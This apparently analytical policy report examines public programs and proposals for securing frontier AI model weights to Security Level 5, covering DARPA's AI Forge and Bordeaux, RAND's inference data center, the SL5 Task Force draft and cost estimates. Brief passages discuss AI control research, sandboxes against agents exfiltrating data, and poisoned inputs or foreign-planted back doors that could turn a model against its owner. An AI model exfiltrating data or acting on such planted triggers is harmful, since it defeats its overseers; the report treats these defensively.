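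The University of Notre Dame has $2.8 million for an engine that encrypts data inside the memory where it is stored, which reduces the number of data transfers that can leak information. The goal is to encrypt five times faster than current hardware with one sixtieth of the energy, and to leak less through timing and power use. The engine is intended for missile sensors, but lower energy use would also matter in a data center that encrypted all traffic between its accelerators.

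The Army Research Laboratory has $0.6 million to improve a printable ink, made of reactive silicon, that destroys a device when someone tampers with it. This makes sense for a weapon lost on a battlefield, but in a data center, erasing the keys would normally be enough. With that approach, a false alarm would not destroy a $30,000 accelerator.

GUARD, these three projects and the Army's survey of advanced chip packages total about $17 million, which would buy fewer than 600 accelerators at $30,000 each. The money is enough to produce prototypes, but none of the projects has a frontier data center as its customer.

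### AI Forge: research on how models behave

DARPA set up AI Forge with NSF and CAISI in response to the Action Plan. DARPA's *AI Forge* guide for research teams lists 15 challenges, five in each of the plan's three areas. Interpretability researchers try to find out why a model answers or acts as it does. AI control researchers develop ways to keep a model within the limits its operators set. Adversarial robustness researchers aim to keep a model working properly when someone feeds it misleading inputs or corrupted training data.

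All of this could succeed completely without making the weights any harder to steal. An intruder can copy the weight file from a server just as easily if the model's owner understands every number in it. Training a model to resist manipulation doesn't protect the file either, and the company's controls don't apply to a stolen copy.

Two of the 15 challenges are more relevant to weight security. One is to build secure sandboxes, which would stop an AI agent from sending out sensitive data or carrying it between classification levels. Agents at AI companies increasingly write code and run experiments near the weights, so a good sandbox would close one route for theft, though not others, such as a bribed administrator or a tampered chip. The other challenge concerns provenance, a verifiable record of where a model and its parts came from. Digital signatures can show that somebody has changed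 a model, but not that somebody has copied it.

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that companies neglect the problems it targets because they have no immediate commercial payoff. IAPS makes much the same argument for weight security. AI Forge's list of challenges came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, and it does not include protecting weights. The omission may be weak evidence of how the participants ranked the problem, because the Action Plan had already fixed the three areas.

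Late in the summer of 2026, AI Forge was still getting started. NSF had announced that a nonprofit would run the forum of universities, companies and agencies that would choose and fund the projects. DARPA's *AI Forge* web page reports nearly 130 responses to the first call for interest. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the forum's website, listed 129 institutions and no active projects. In the first round, each project could last 12 months and cost up to $1.5 million, not counting computing time. Funding one project at that limit for each of the 15 challenges would cost $22.5 million per round.

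DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so it could add weight security without creating a new program. Some of the research would fit the format. A year and that amount of money would be enough for a university team to measure how much information a commercial accelerator leaks through its power use. Designing a hardened accelerator would take much longer and cost far more. The rules also exclude the national laboratories, which have long experience guarding secrets. DARPA expects teams to release their results under open-source licenses, which helps adoption but is awkward when the results describe how to break into chips that companies are using.

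### Bordeaux

DARPA's other recent program, Bordeaux, explicitly includes AI hardware, but almost nothing else about it is public. In a solicitation published on March 2, DARPA requested proposals on "cyber security, artificial intelligence (AI) models, and AI hardware" (*Bordeaux*, 2026). The "Program Background" section is a single sentence stating that Bordeaux will research "cyber security performance in AI," and the technical requirements are in a classified addendum. Keller (2026) reported in *March briefings set for top-secret program blending cyber security and artificial intelligence* that DARPA would brief interested companies on March 16 and 17 and that no further details were public.

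The work is top secret and run as a special access program, so people need individual approval in addition to a clearance. Bidders had to be American, and each organization could request access for at most 12 people while writing its proposal. The schedule begins with three months to set up security, followed by two 18-month research phases. DARPA also asked for a rough cost estimate for a possible 12-month transition phase but did not commit to that phase. It planned to make several awards through other transaction agreements, which are flexible contracts suited to companies unfamiliar with Pentagon procurement.

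The public text does not show whether the purpose is defensive. "Cyber security performance in AI" could refer to protecting models and chips from theft, but it could equally refer to how well AI systems find flaws in other people's computers, or to attacks on foreign AI systems. DARPA asked bidders to discuss how suitable their approach would be for use in a transition partner's operations. This suggests that the agency had a government user in mind, but that user could be a unit that defends networks or one that breaks into them.

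Proposals were originally due on May 15, but SamSearch's *Bordeaux Program Solicitation* (2026) shows a new deadline of May 22. It also calls the second research phase an option, which would let DARPA stop after the first. On June 5, DARPA suspended the solicitation because of a "system discrepancy" and told bidders to stop work on their proposals, according to G2Xchange's *Bordeaux Program Solicitation* (2026). Nothing public indicates that DARPA has since lifted the suspension, or closed the solicitation and issued a new one, though it could continue a program this secret without an announcement.

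Even if Bordeaux is defensive and starts again soon, AI companies may benefit little from it. A program beginning in January 2027 would run until the end of March 2030, and chip makers will have replaced their accelerators at least once or twice by then. The results would also start out inside a special access program, so a company would need the government's agreement to use them in a product it sells worldwide.

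### The NSA's AI Security Center, and work in Europe

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to share what it knows about threats to AI systems. In April 2024 the center and partner agencies in five countries published advice on deploying AI securely. They recommended storing model weights in a tightly restricted part of the network or in a hardware security module, and considering protection against emissions and other side channels. The storage advice is sound, but it does not help protect weights while they are in use.

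In June 2025, House members from both parties introduced a bill that would direct the NSA's AI Security Center to write a security playbook for AI developers on preventing theft by foreign states. A playbook would be a good way to share warnings and methods the NSA already has, but it would not fund the development of better chips.

The British government has already supported one relevant technology, Arm's prototype CHERI processor. Its more recent AI research programs are closer to AI Forge. In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modeled partly on DARPA, began a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI to obtain mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do. In 2025, the government's AI Security Institute announced a fund of more than £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Neither program focuses mainly on weight theft. At NIST's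 workshop, Tom Green of the University of Bristol described applying a British government security framework to a national AI supercomputer. This work provides useful experience but relies on existing methods.

The European Union funds SHASAI (secure hardware and software for AI systems), a project with 16 partners that runs from November 2025 to April 2029. The partners will test their methods on farm and food machinery, eye-tracking devices for health care, and remotely driven delivery vehicles, according to *Проєкт SHASAI націлен на захист AI-систем від кіберзагроз, що зростають* in the Ukrainian publication Компьютерное Обозрение. These are small systems that manufacturers sell in large numbers, so the project has more in common with GUARD than with defending a cluster.

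### The gaps by capability

The table compares the six missing capabilities with the current programs, including some from the earlier military research. "None visible" means none of the programs described so far funds the work. Bordeaux or another classified program might fund it, as might a public program not covered here.

| Missing capability | Nearest current work | Who it is for | Public funder for a frontier AI cluster |
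|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened accelerators | GUARD; the encryption engine and the self-destructing ink | Military equipment in the field | None visible |
| Confidential computing across a cluster | GUARD, for single modules; DPRIVE's chips for encrypted computing | Field equipment; small encrypted tasks | None visible |
| Verified software | PROVERS and TRACTOR | Military software and older C programs | DARPA pays for general tools; none visible for software that handles weights |
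| Trusted supply chain | The Pentagon's chip assurance work; the Army's survey of chip packages | Mainly custom military chips | None visible |
| Secure facilities | CAISI's framework; the AI705 proposal | AI data centers | NIST and CAISI pay for standards; none visible for research or construction at AI companies |
| Screened staff | The planned personnel part of the data center framework | AI data centers | Standards only; none visible for vetting |

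## What would a dedicated program to reach Security Level 5 do?

Several research groups have proposed ways to do what current public programs don't. The most complete plan is *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), which Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's weight security report, wrote for IFP. It covers hardware, software, staff, buildings and testing. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes a site that gives up many of a data center's usual functions so that it can be built with existing technology. Any publicly funded program must also justify using taxpayers' money to help protect the property of some of the world's richest companies.

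### Should the companies pay for it themselves?

A company bears only part of the harm when someone steals its model or tampers with it. IFP gives the example of a foreign state that plants a back door in an AI system and saves it for a war. The back door doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. Companies may also keep useful information to themselves. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without a link to a foreign government. An intelligence agency might have been better able to judge whether there was such a link.

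Competition adds to the problem because a company that moves its researchers onto a slow, closed network will probably release its next model later than rivals that do not. In an earlier submission to the White House, IFP called this a clear market failure. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of these companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

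One objection is that AI companies have the incentive and the money to fund this research themselves. IFP concedes that they have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property. According to IAPS, data center operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI. Just 0.1% of $100 billion is $100 million, more than DARPA budgeted for four years of SSITH. The companies already do some of this work. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have published a report on using confidential computing to protect model weights and users' data, and security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard.

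Whether a company should pay for the research itself depends on how much it would lose from a theft. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research program costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the program is worth $200 million to the company and $2.2 billion to the country. The company would turn it down even though the country should want it. But if the company stood to lose $10 billion, the program would be worth $1 billion to it, and it should pay without any help. The case for leaving the funding to companies therefore becomes stronger as models become more valuable to their owners.

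Even a company with that much at stake might not pay for the research, because a chip maker that hardens its accelerators will sell them to everyone, including the company's rivals. The largest developers could share the cost, and their work on the draft standard suggests that they can cooperate, but writing a standard costs far less than developing a chip. They also need some things they can't buy, such as the government's vetting records and testers who know how foreign intelligence services work. The reply is convincing for the cost of buying and running the protections, but it is much weaker for shared research and fails for anything that only the government has.

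Rules could deal with the competitive problem without research money. IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones," where the government would speed up permits and power supply for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts and require security commitments in return. Faster construction would offset some of the cost of security. However, the zones would work best alongside research, because the government can't usefully require a protection that nobody knows how to build. IFP acknowledged that existing standards do not cover the most sophisticated attackers.

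### Optionality

Nevo's plan for IFP recommends optionality, which means developing the tools for SL5 and deciding later whether to use them. The government could then require their use, pay companies to adopt them, or leave the choice to the companies. IFP argues that this does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to accept the restrictions until a model becomes important enough.

The SL5 Task Force, the industry group behind the draft standard, has adopted the same strategy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group's mission as enabling American AI companies to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. It also predicts that, on the current path, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

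Developing SL5 as an option for later makes sense for research, since a government can pay for a better chip without knowing who will need it, but it has two weaknesses as a way to protect weights. First, a company that waits until a model is dangerous to switch to SL5 may already have lost the weights, or may bring an intruder's hidden software into the secure site. Second, switching could delay the company by a few months when its model is about to automate AI research. It would then have more to lose from a delay than at any earlier time, and its rivals may be just as close. Without a rule or agreement that binds all of them, each company could have the tools and still decline to use them.

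A company would have to pay part of the cost early in any case. It would have to buy the hardened chips, build the shielded rooms and vet the staff years before it knew whether it would activate SL5. It couldn't add tamper sensors to its existing chips in six months, for example.

### What the sprint would fund

For hardware, IFP wants research on chips and whole clusters that resist physical and side-channel attacks, and on ways to hide timing without slowing AI work too much. It also wants public test sites where specialists would attack AI hardware and measure what it leaks. The research would reach at least technology readiness level (TRL) 5, about where the SSITH designs were when DARPA tested them, so a chip maker would still have to do the most expensive part of the work.

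The supply chain work would start by mapping every component's path from the factory to the data center, including shipping routes. The government would then look for parts with a single source, compare the price and performance of alternatives, and possibly keep lists of trusted suppliers. IFP also suggests a reserve of critical components, modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. Accelerators are a poor choice because they are out of date within a couple of years, but transformers, cables and cooling equipment would keep their value much longer.

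A reserve would also help after sabotage. A 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, warned that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. The report predicted that China, which makes many of the replacement parts, would probably delay their shipment. The details of the attack are redacted, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Most measures that keep weights secret would not stop this kind of attack.

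The software package has to deal with the code of leading AI companies, which IFP says can run to billions of lines. At seL4's rate of about 300 verified lines per person-year, a proof for one billion lines would take more than three million person-years. IFP therefore combines formal verification with less labor-intensive methods. Analysts would audit existing programs and the outside code those programs depend on, and new tools would rewrite insecure parts or replace them with verified ones. IFP also wants a DARPA program on formal verification specifically for frontier AI, with tools that engineers can use without special training.

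IFP proposes that the government help with background checks on staff, citing the nuclear industry as a precedent, although employment law might have to change first. Employees would access the weights through approved interfaces that limit how much data can pass, and those who need freer access would work on a network with no outside connection. Staff would also have a clear way to report threats and suspicious approaches to the government, and the few people able to undermine security single-handedly might eventually get special protection. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions is a better long-term answer, because it is meant to ensure that no one can undermine security alone.

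The fifth package may be the most useful. Every three months, a team led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using unpublished software flaws, break-ins and deception. In some exercises, the attackers would start with an employee's credentials, to test the defenses against a disloyal insider. Neither SSITH's bug bounty nor the helicopter trial was nearly as demanding a test. The companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Those fixes could remove flaws that the agencies use for spying, so the agencies would be tempted to keep their best methods out of the exercises.

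### From a feasibility study to a full site

IFP proposes to build secure AI data centers in three steps.

1. A feasibility study examines whether the government could convert existing public or commercial sites. It also works out construction requirements, legal powers and ways to run the sites.
2. Small pilot sites do inference, which means running finished models, but not pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a new one. Engineers use the pilots to test SL5 components one by one, train staff and solve design problems. The pilots also run sensitive work for government customers.
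3. The government and industry build full-scale SL5 sites, which the government would own, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The pilots are also intended for emergencies. If a company discovers only after training that its model is critical to national security, it could move the model to a pilot site. This would protect the weights from then on, but someone may have already copied them during the months they spent in a less secure data center.

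The step from pilot to full site is the hardest, because inference pilots leave out much of what makes training difficult to secure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that training moves extremely large amounts of data between machines inside the cluster. Traditional defenses concentrate on traffic entering or leaving a building, and inspecting all the internal traffic is much less practical. The analysis also warns that attackers can spread through the whole cluster if they take over its management systems, including the small controllers that let administrators operate each server remotely. An inference pilot would have these controllers too, so it could at least test their protection.

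In its earlier submission, IFP asked the Pentagon to build and run a pilot cluster at only SL4, the level meant to stop routine operations by leading state services. IFP judged that this was likely achievable within a few years. Such a pilot would provide operating experience sooner, but whether it could later be upgraded to SL5 would depend on the building, since shielding is hard to add afterwards. A sensible compromise would be to build the site to SL5 standards and start with SL4 equipment.

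The same submission proposed a prize for enclosures that resist or respond to tampering with high-end chips and servers without greatly reducing their speed. An enclosure has an important advantage over the hardened processors in DARPA's programs, because its inventors would not need access to NVIDIA's closed designs. But it needs openings for power, coolant and very fast data connections, and a probe could enter or a signal could escape through any of them. A prize also needs a clear test of success, and it is hard to write one for resistance to a state, since the judges would have to be skilled attackers with plenty of time.

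### Where IAPS would start

IAPS gives clearer reasons than the other groups for its choice of research topics. It looked for weaknesses that are unique to AI hardware, that require a state's advanced capabilities to exploit, and that several suppliers share responsibility for fixing. Interviews and other input from 21 experts led to three priorities: side channels in AI chips, tampering in the supply chain, and theft of the weight files. For theft, IAPS distinguishes the main network from the management network, which administrators use to control the machines. Limiting outgoing traffic does little if the limit applies only to the main network.

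IAPS proposes a data center standard that would start at current best practice and rise in phases to a level that stops sophisticated states. NIST's draft analysis is a start on the first phase. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but the expectations in the draft may end up in federal purchasing requirements, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Companies that want to sell to the government would then have to meet them.

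### The Task Force's draft standard

Researchers and chip makers can use the draft SL5 standard to see what AI companies would ask for, though it does not fund any research. Thiergart and colleagues limited the first version to measures that take years to prepare, so that companies can start on those now and add the rest later.

Their design puts all work on the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within it, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves," where only tested and signed programs may run and nobody may write code interactively. Researchers and AI models that run experiments work in the rest of the closed network. This would be a large change for some companies. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the director of the SL5 Task Force said weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

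Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits outgoing traffic. The draft doesn't specify the limit, but a company could calculate it. If stealing a 10-terabyte model must take at least five years, the limit is about 63 kilobytes per second, or roughly 16,000 tokens. A thief might settle for a compressed copy, so if a version a quarter of the size still works well, the limit has to be four times lower.

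A company can get more use out of a low limit on the data leaving the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave. The guarded model could also send out only the plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out.

The limit makes it very hard to train one model at several sites. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted disks or similar media. The draft mentions that updates might be carried between sites once a day, but acknowledges that training across sites may prove infeasible under this rule.

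They also list the security features an accelerator needs. It must hold its own secret keys, reject unsigned code, encrypt its links to other accelerators, and resist tampering wherever it handles unencrypted data. It must also control access to its own memory. When encrypted weights arrive, the accelerator blocks the host computer's access before decrypting them, and it encrypts any results before restoring access. Companies are supposed to require these features in their purchase contracts while the chip maker is still designing the chip.

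The draft marks several points where a company might need the government.

- Vetting: The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity and has every employee fill in a private version of the government's clearance form. People with direct custody of weights go through a new check every 13 months. Its authors doubt that even this is enough without government information or new legal powers.
- Equipment: Besides Type 1 encryption devices, the government could give companies access to the Trusted Foundry program for some components.
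- Inspection: A company's own security chief would certify its secure rooms, and the authors ask whether this means much compared with government approval.

The draft requires all data from outside to stay in quarantine until it passes screening, because it could contain text or code designed to sabotage a model or turn it against its owner. Thiergart and colleagues say that today's screening methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Meeting this requirement therefore depends on research that may not succeed. None of the older military programs worked on this problem, though it overlaps with AI Forge's research on adversarial robustness.

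### RAND's inference data center

RAND's researchers reduced the need for new technology by having the data center do less. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes how RAND's Steve Comer and the security consultant William Young approached a closely similar design. They listed the losses that the site must prevent and the steps in its work, and cut every step and feature that the site could do without. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside."

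The first two columns of the table give their main choices. The last column is an inference about the consequences.

| Topic | Choice | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delays | Immediate answers at any time |
| Software and connections | Fixed software and no networking | Frequent updates, and AI agents that use the internet |
| Design | Custom-built for one purpose | Cheap standard equipment, and the freedom to use it for something else |
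| Materials | Strict limits on what enters | Easy delivery of spare parts and new chips |
| People | Very few on site | Quick repairs |

RAND's published design divides the site into strictly separated parts. Data passes between them through data diodes, which carry it in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a detector at the other, so nothing can travel back, whatever the software does. Questions can reach the model through one diode, but answers have to leave through another, and a diode doesn't check what it carries. RAND therefore adds formally verified protocols, or rules for exchanging data, between the parts. Each component has only the few features it needs, which leaves much less to prove than on an ordinary server.

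RAND describes the site as an SL5 facility that builders could start on today with proven technology. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerators lack features SL5 needs, but the two claims could both be true, because the site's restrictions partly make up for the lack of hardened chips. If almost nobody can touch the accelerators, no outside network reaches them, and their software never changes, an attacker has few chances to exploit their weaknesses.

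However, "proven technology" describes only the components. Nobody has publicly tested the complete system against a state, and RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps. As recently as 2024, RAND concluded that no one could achieve SL5. The design is also vulnerable to chips altered before delivery, although a malicious chip would still have to send data out through a verified path.

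The design's largest limitation is that models can't be trained at the site. The weights have to come from somewhere else, probably an ordinary data center with weaker security. RAND accepts that the restrictions make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A defense ministry could use the site to analyze secret documents with a model that it replaces once or twice a year, but an AI company could not use it to develop its next model or to serve millions of customers.

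### Agreements, conflicts and remaining gaps

All these groups want builders to include security from the start, because much of it is difficult or impossible to add later. They also agree that ordinary cybersecurity is not enough and that physical access to the machines needs much stricter control. IFP and RAND both favor starting with inference, so RAND's site could serve as IFP's first pilot. The Task Force's chip requirements could guide the research for later pilots.

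The main disagreement is over how flexible the system should be. The Task Force designed its network for researchers who train models and run experiments every day, so it accepts a large, changing system and tries to contain the damage. Comer and Young doubt that this can work well against a state. Their objection is strong, given how often the older programs found flaws where complex parts connected. But RAND's design does not allow training or modifying models, which a company needs to do if it expects AI to automate its research. Such a company has to accept the more complex system or leave its most valuable work outside SL5.

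Every missing capability appears in at least one proposal, so the gaps are in the details. The last column is again a judgment.

| Missing capability | Main proposals | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened accelerators | IFP's research and enclosure prize; IAPS's work on side channels; the Task Force's chip requirements | Turning a prototype into a product |
| Confidential computing across a cluster | IFP's research; the Task Force's encrypted links and memory control | A defense against composition attacks that works at full scale |
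| Verified software | IFP's tools; RAND's verified protocols | A precise rule for what an AI company's model may send out |
| Trusted supply chain | IFP's map, supplier lists and reserve; IAPS's shift away from Chinese parts | A practical way to find a malicious chip inside a finished accelerator |
| Secure facilities | IFP's pilots; RAND's inference site; the Task Force's building rules | A tested design for frontier training |
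| Screened staff | IFP's background checks; the Task Force's five levels | Legal access to government records |

No proposal offers a way to sell the public access to a model from an SL5 site. The Task Force's network has no publicly accessible systems, and the Task Force assumes that the most valuable models will mainly do research inside the company. If companies keep selling access to their best models, they will have to keep copies of the weights in data centers below SL5, and thieves would target those data centers instead.

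The plans also don't include a guaranteed buyer, which the STU-III telephone had and the high-assurance computers of the 1980s lacked. The Task Force tells companies to ask chip makers for security features early, but it doesn't commit them to buying the result. IFP's earlier submission recommended advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if it meets set criteria, but it suggested them for research on how AI models work, not for hardened chips.

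## What would it cost and how long would it take?

The proposals for reaching SL5 contain very few prices. Judging by earlier public programs, the research would cost between $100 million and $600 million, and a single full-size secure data center at least $7 billion. Time is a bigger problem than money. A typical DARPA program awarded in January 2027 would end in spring 2030. An accelerator based on its results would probably reach data centers around 2033, several years after the SL5 Task Force's target date.

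### The published figures

Nevo's plan for IFP describes two to three years of coordinated work by government agencies. Its only cost estimate is "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centers. It gives no figure for the research, the feasibility study or the pilot sites.

IAPS proposes two DARPA program managers and suggests funding their research through other transaction agreements, small-business grants and prizes. Its executive summary doesn't estimate the cost. The managers themselves would cost about $2.1 million over three years, based on IFP's assumption, in a separate analysis of CAISI's budget, that a government technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year including overhead. If each manager ran a program the size of SSITH, at about $71 million, the total would be about $145 million.

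The published summary of RAND's inference data center gives no price, and Thiergart and colleagues don't say what their SL5 buildings and accelerators would cost.

The most detailed public budget is for CAISI, though little of it concerns weight theft. According to IFP, CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, including part of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all its work under the AI Action Plan, such as testing models, tracking foreign AI and shaping international standards. Security standards for data centers are a small part of that work, and none of the money is for developing chips or constructing buildings.

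IFP also estimated that a minimal version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, but warned that this version could not proactively protect AI companies' intellectual property. The White House request is for almost exactly that amount. IFP compares the $84 million to the cost of a medium-sized DARPA project, but CAISI would need that much every year, while DARPA's SSITH program spent less than that over four years.

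In August 2026, IFP repeated the $84 million figure in a list of 23 recommendations on automated AI research. It also recommended that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, but the list does not include a cost for this work.

Single components can be cheap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway that removes hidden signals from a cluster's traffic, including those in message timing and address fields. The gateway is meant to let an inspector check what a cluster has been doing without giving anyone a secret way to send data out. The exit from a weight enclave has a similar problem. According to the paper, a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team. At $350,000 per person, a team of six would cost $2.1 million a year.

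The highest estimate is for an AI company's own spending. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. If he is even roughly right, the companies' own costs will far exceed the cost of the research. Citing an interim RAND report, he also said that some of the research could take up to five years.

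### A worked budget for the research

The budget below is arithmetic based on earlier public programs and a few assumptions. It is not an official estimate.

| Research task | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened accelerators and encrypted links | One program the size of SSITH: $71 million | Three such programs: $214 million |
| Test chip | The price of Lockheed Martin's HARD contract: $14 million | Ten times that: $136 million |
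| Verified software | 10,000 lines of code: $12 million | 50,000 lines: $58 million |
| Supply chain inspection | The first phase of RAMP, the Pentagon's chip assurance pilot: $25 million | One program the size of SSITH: $71 million |
| Hostile testing | Galois's SSITH contracts: $14 million | 100 testers for three years: $105 million |
| **Total** | **$136 million** | **$584 million** |

The software figures use seL4's rate of about 300 verified lines per person-year. At that rate, 50,000 lines take 167 person-years, or $58 million at $350,000 per person-year. The testers cost the same per person.

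The test chip's cost is the most uncertain. HARD was a small custom chip, and a chip made on a process as advanced as Blackwell's would cost far more to design and manufacture. The factor of ten is a guess and could easily be too low. The older prices are also not adjusted for inflation, which would add perhaps a third to those from 2017.

Neither case includes the cost of turning the results into a product. For the STU-III secure telephone, the NSA spent $5 million on the design competition, while prototypes and production lines were expected to cost another $44 million, almost nine times as much. At the same ratio, chip makers would have to spend between $1.2 billion and $5.1 billion to turn the research into products. One telephone from the 1980s is weak evidence for the exact ratio, but the research clearly costs less than the work that follows it.

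### What the pilot and full-size sites would cost

No public program has built a shielded AI data center and published the bill, so the figures for the sites depend more on assumptions:

- An accelerator costs $30,000.
- An ordinary data center costs twice as much as its accelerators, once the builder has paid for servers, networks, power, cooling and the building.
- SL5 protection adds 25 percent to that in the low case and 100 percent in the high case.

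IAPS reports that frontier clusters contain hundreds of thousands of chips, so the full-size site has 100,000 accelerators in the low case and 500,000 in the high case.

| Site | Accelerators | Ordinary cost | Added for security | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, low | 1,000 | $60 million | $15 million | $75 million |
| Pilot, high | 10,000 | $600 million | $600 million | $1.2 billion |
| Full size, low | 100,000 | $6 billion | $1.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
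| Full size, high | 500,000 | $30 billion | $30 billion | $60 billion |

IFP's "tens of billions" figure fits the upper part of this range. Most of the money in the low case pays for a data center that an AI company might have built anyway. If a secure site replaces an ordinary one, the extra cost is only the amount in the fourth column.

Research, one pilot and one full-size site would together cost $7.7 billion in the low case and about $62 billion in the high case. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. The whole program would cost between 1 and 9 percent of that amount, which includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and excludes other companies that build AI data centers. The four companies' planned spending averages about $83 million an hour, so about seven hours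 of it would equal the high-case cost of the research. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites projections that spending by the largest cloud companies will pass $1 trillion by 2027.

The research is cheap by the industry's standards and within the normal range for DARPA. But a full-size site would cost more than anything the government has recently funded in chip security. The Pentagon's $3.2 billion Secure Enclave award to Intel would cover less than half the cost of the cheapest version.

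### The price of a delay

Security measures also cost money if they make a data center open later. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 percent of its total value. In the underlying model, how soon a site starts running matters more than energy prices or tax breaks.

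If the loss grows in proportion to size, a six-month delay at a one-gigawatt site would cost about $2.5 billion. A company deciding whether to shield a building may therefore worry more about the opening date than about the price of the metal. Public research could produce a standard shielded design that builders can use without months of extra engineering. Avoiding a six-month delay at one gigawatt-scale site would save more than four times the high-case cost of all the research.

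Given the same figures, companies are unlikely to add SL5 protection to existing sites, because they would have to stop using a valuable building during the work.

### Could the option exist by 2028 or 2029?

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the director of the SL5 Task Force said the group wanted AI companies to have the option of SL5 within three years, but that the work really needed to happen in one to two. The Task Force's March 2026 draft standard sets the target at 2028 or 2029, up to a year and a half later than the three-year goal.

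If IFP's sprint began in January 2027, it would end in January 2029 or January 2030. The research might take longer, since SSITH and DARPA's suspended Bordeaux program were each scheduled to last 39 months. Even a January 2027 start is optimistic, because it leaves three months to write a call for proposals, judge the bids and sign contracts.

At the end of such a program there would be a tested prototype. The remaining steps to a usable accelerator might look like this, with the durations after the first step being assumptions:

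1. The research program takes 39 months and ends in spring 2030.
2. A chip maker spends 24 months designing an accelerator that includes the results, until spring 2032. Lockheed Martin planned to take the same time for the much simpler HARD chip.
3. Manufacturing, testing and installation take 12 months, until spring 2033.

The program could save time by involving the chip maker long before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. SSITH's first phase lasted 15 months. If the chip maker began its own design that far into the new program, in spring 2028, the accelerator could be ready in spring 2031, two years sooner.

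The designers risk committing to a feature before anyone has seriously attacked it. SSITH's bug bounty found critical flaws more than three years after DARPA announced the program. Chip makers could reduce the risk by putting the parts most likely to change into firmware, which they can update later, although updatable firmware also gives attackers another target.

Even the faster schedule misses the Task Force's target. To have SL5 accelerators installed by the end of 2029, with 24 months for design and 12 for production, a chip maker would need all the requirements by January 2027. The chip could then include only protections that researchers have already worked out. The target is more plausible for a site like RAND's, which doesn't depend on new chips. If work began in January 2027, one year of detailed design and two years of construction would finish the site at the end of 2029.

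### Tasks that can run side by side

RAND's 2024 report advises companies that need to reach several security levels within a few years to start the slowest measures immediately, alongside the easier ones. A public program could do the same. The times below are rough judgments.

| Task | Time needed | When it can start | Help from AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the supply chain | 1 year | Immediately | Moderate; suppliers still have to share their records |
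| Measuring what current accelerators leak | 1 to 2 years | Immediately | Moderate; the measurements need laboratory equipment |
| Verified software | 1 to 3 years | Once the rules for outgoing data are settled | Large |
| Staff vetting | 1 year or more | Immediately, with current legal powers | Small |
| Shielded building | 2 to 3 years | Once there is a site with enough power | Small |
| New accelerator | 3 years after the first research results | Once a chip maker accepts the requirements | Large for parts of the design, very small for manufacturing |
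| Attacks on the complete site | 1 year or more | Once the site is working | Moderate |

The accelerator has to come late because it depends on research results, and the final attacks have to wait for a finished site. Everything else can overlap. The building's design should leave space for later accelerators, which may need different power and cooling.

Some tasks would have to be left out because they would delay the program by many years. The director of the Task Force said there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States or to rely entirely on American staff, and that government clearances take too long for the AI industry. Other controls would have to make up for this, for example by preventing a bad component or employee from sending anything out.

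### Is it already too late?

IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use for SL5 is protecting a company that is approaching that point. If the forecasts are right, an accelerator that arrives in 2031 or 2033 will miss the period it was meant for. The Task Force's director estimated in 2025 that the effort was already about three years late.

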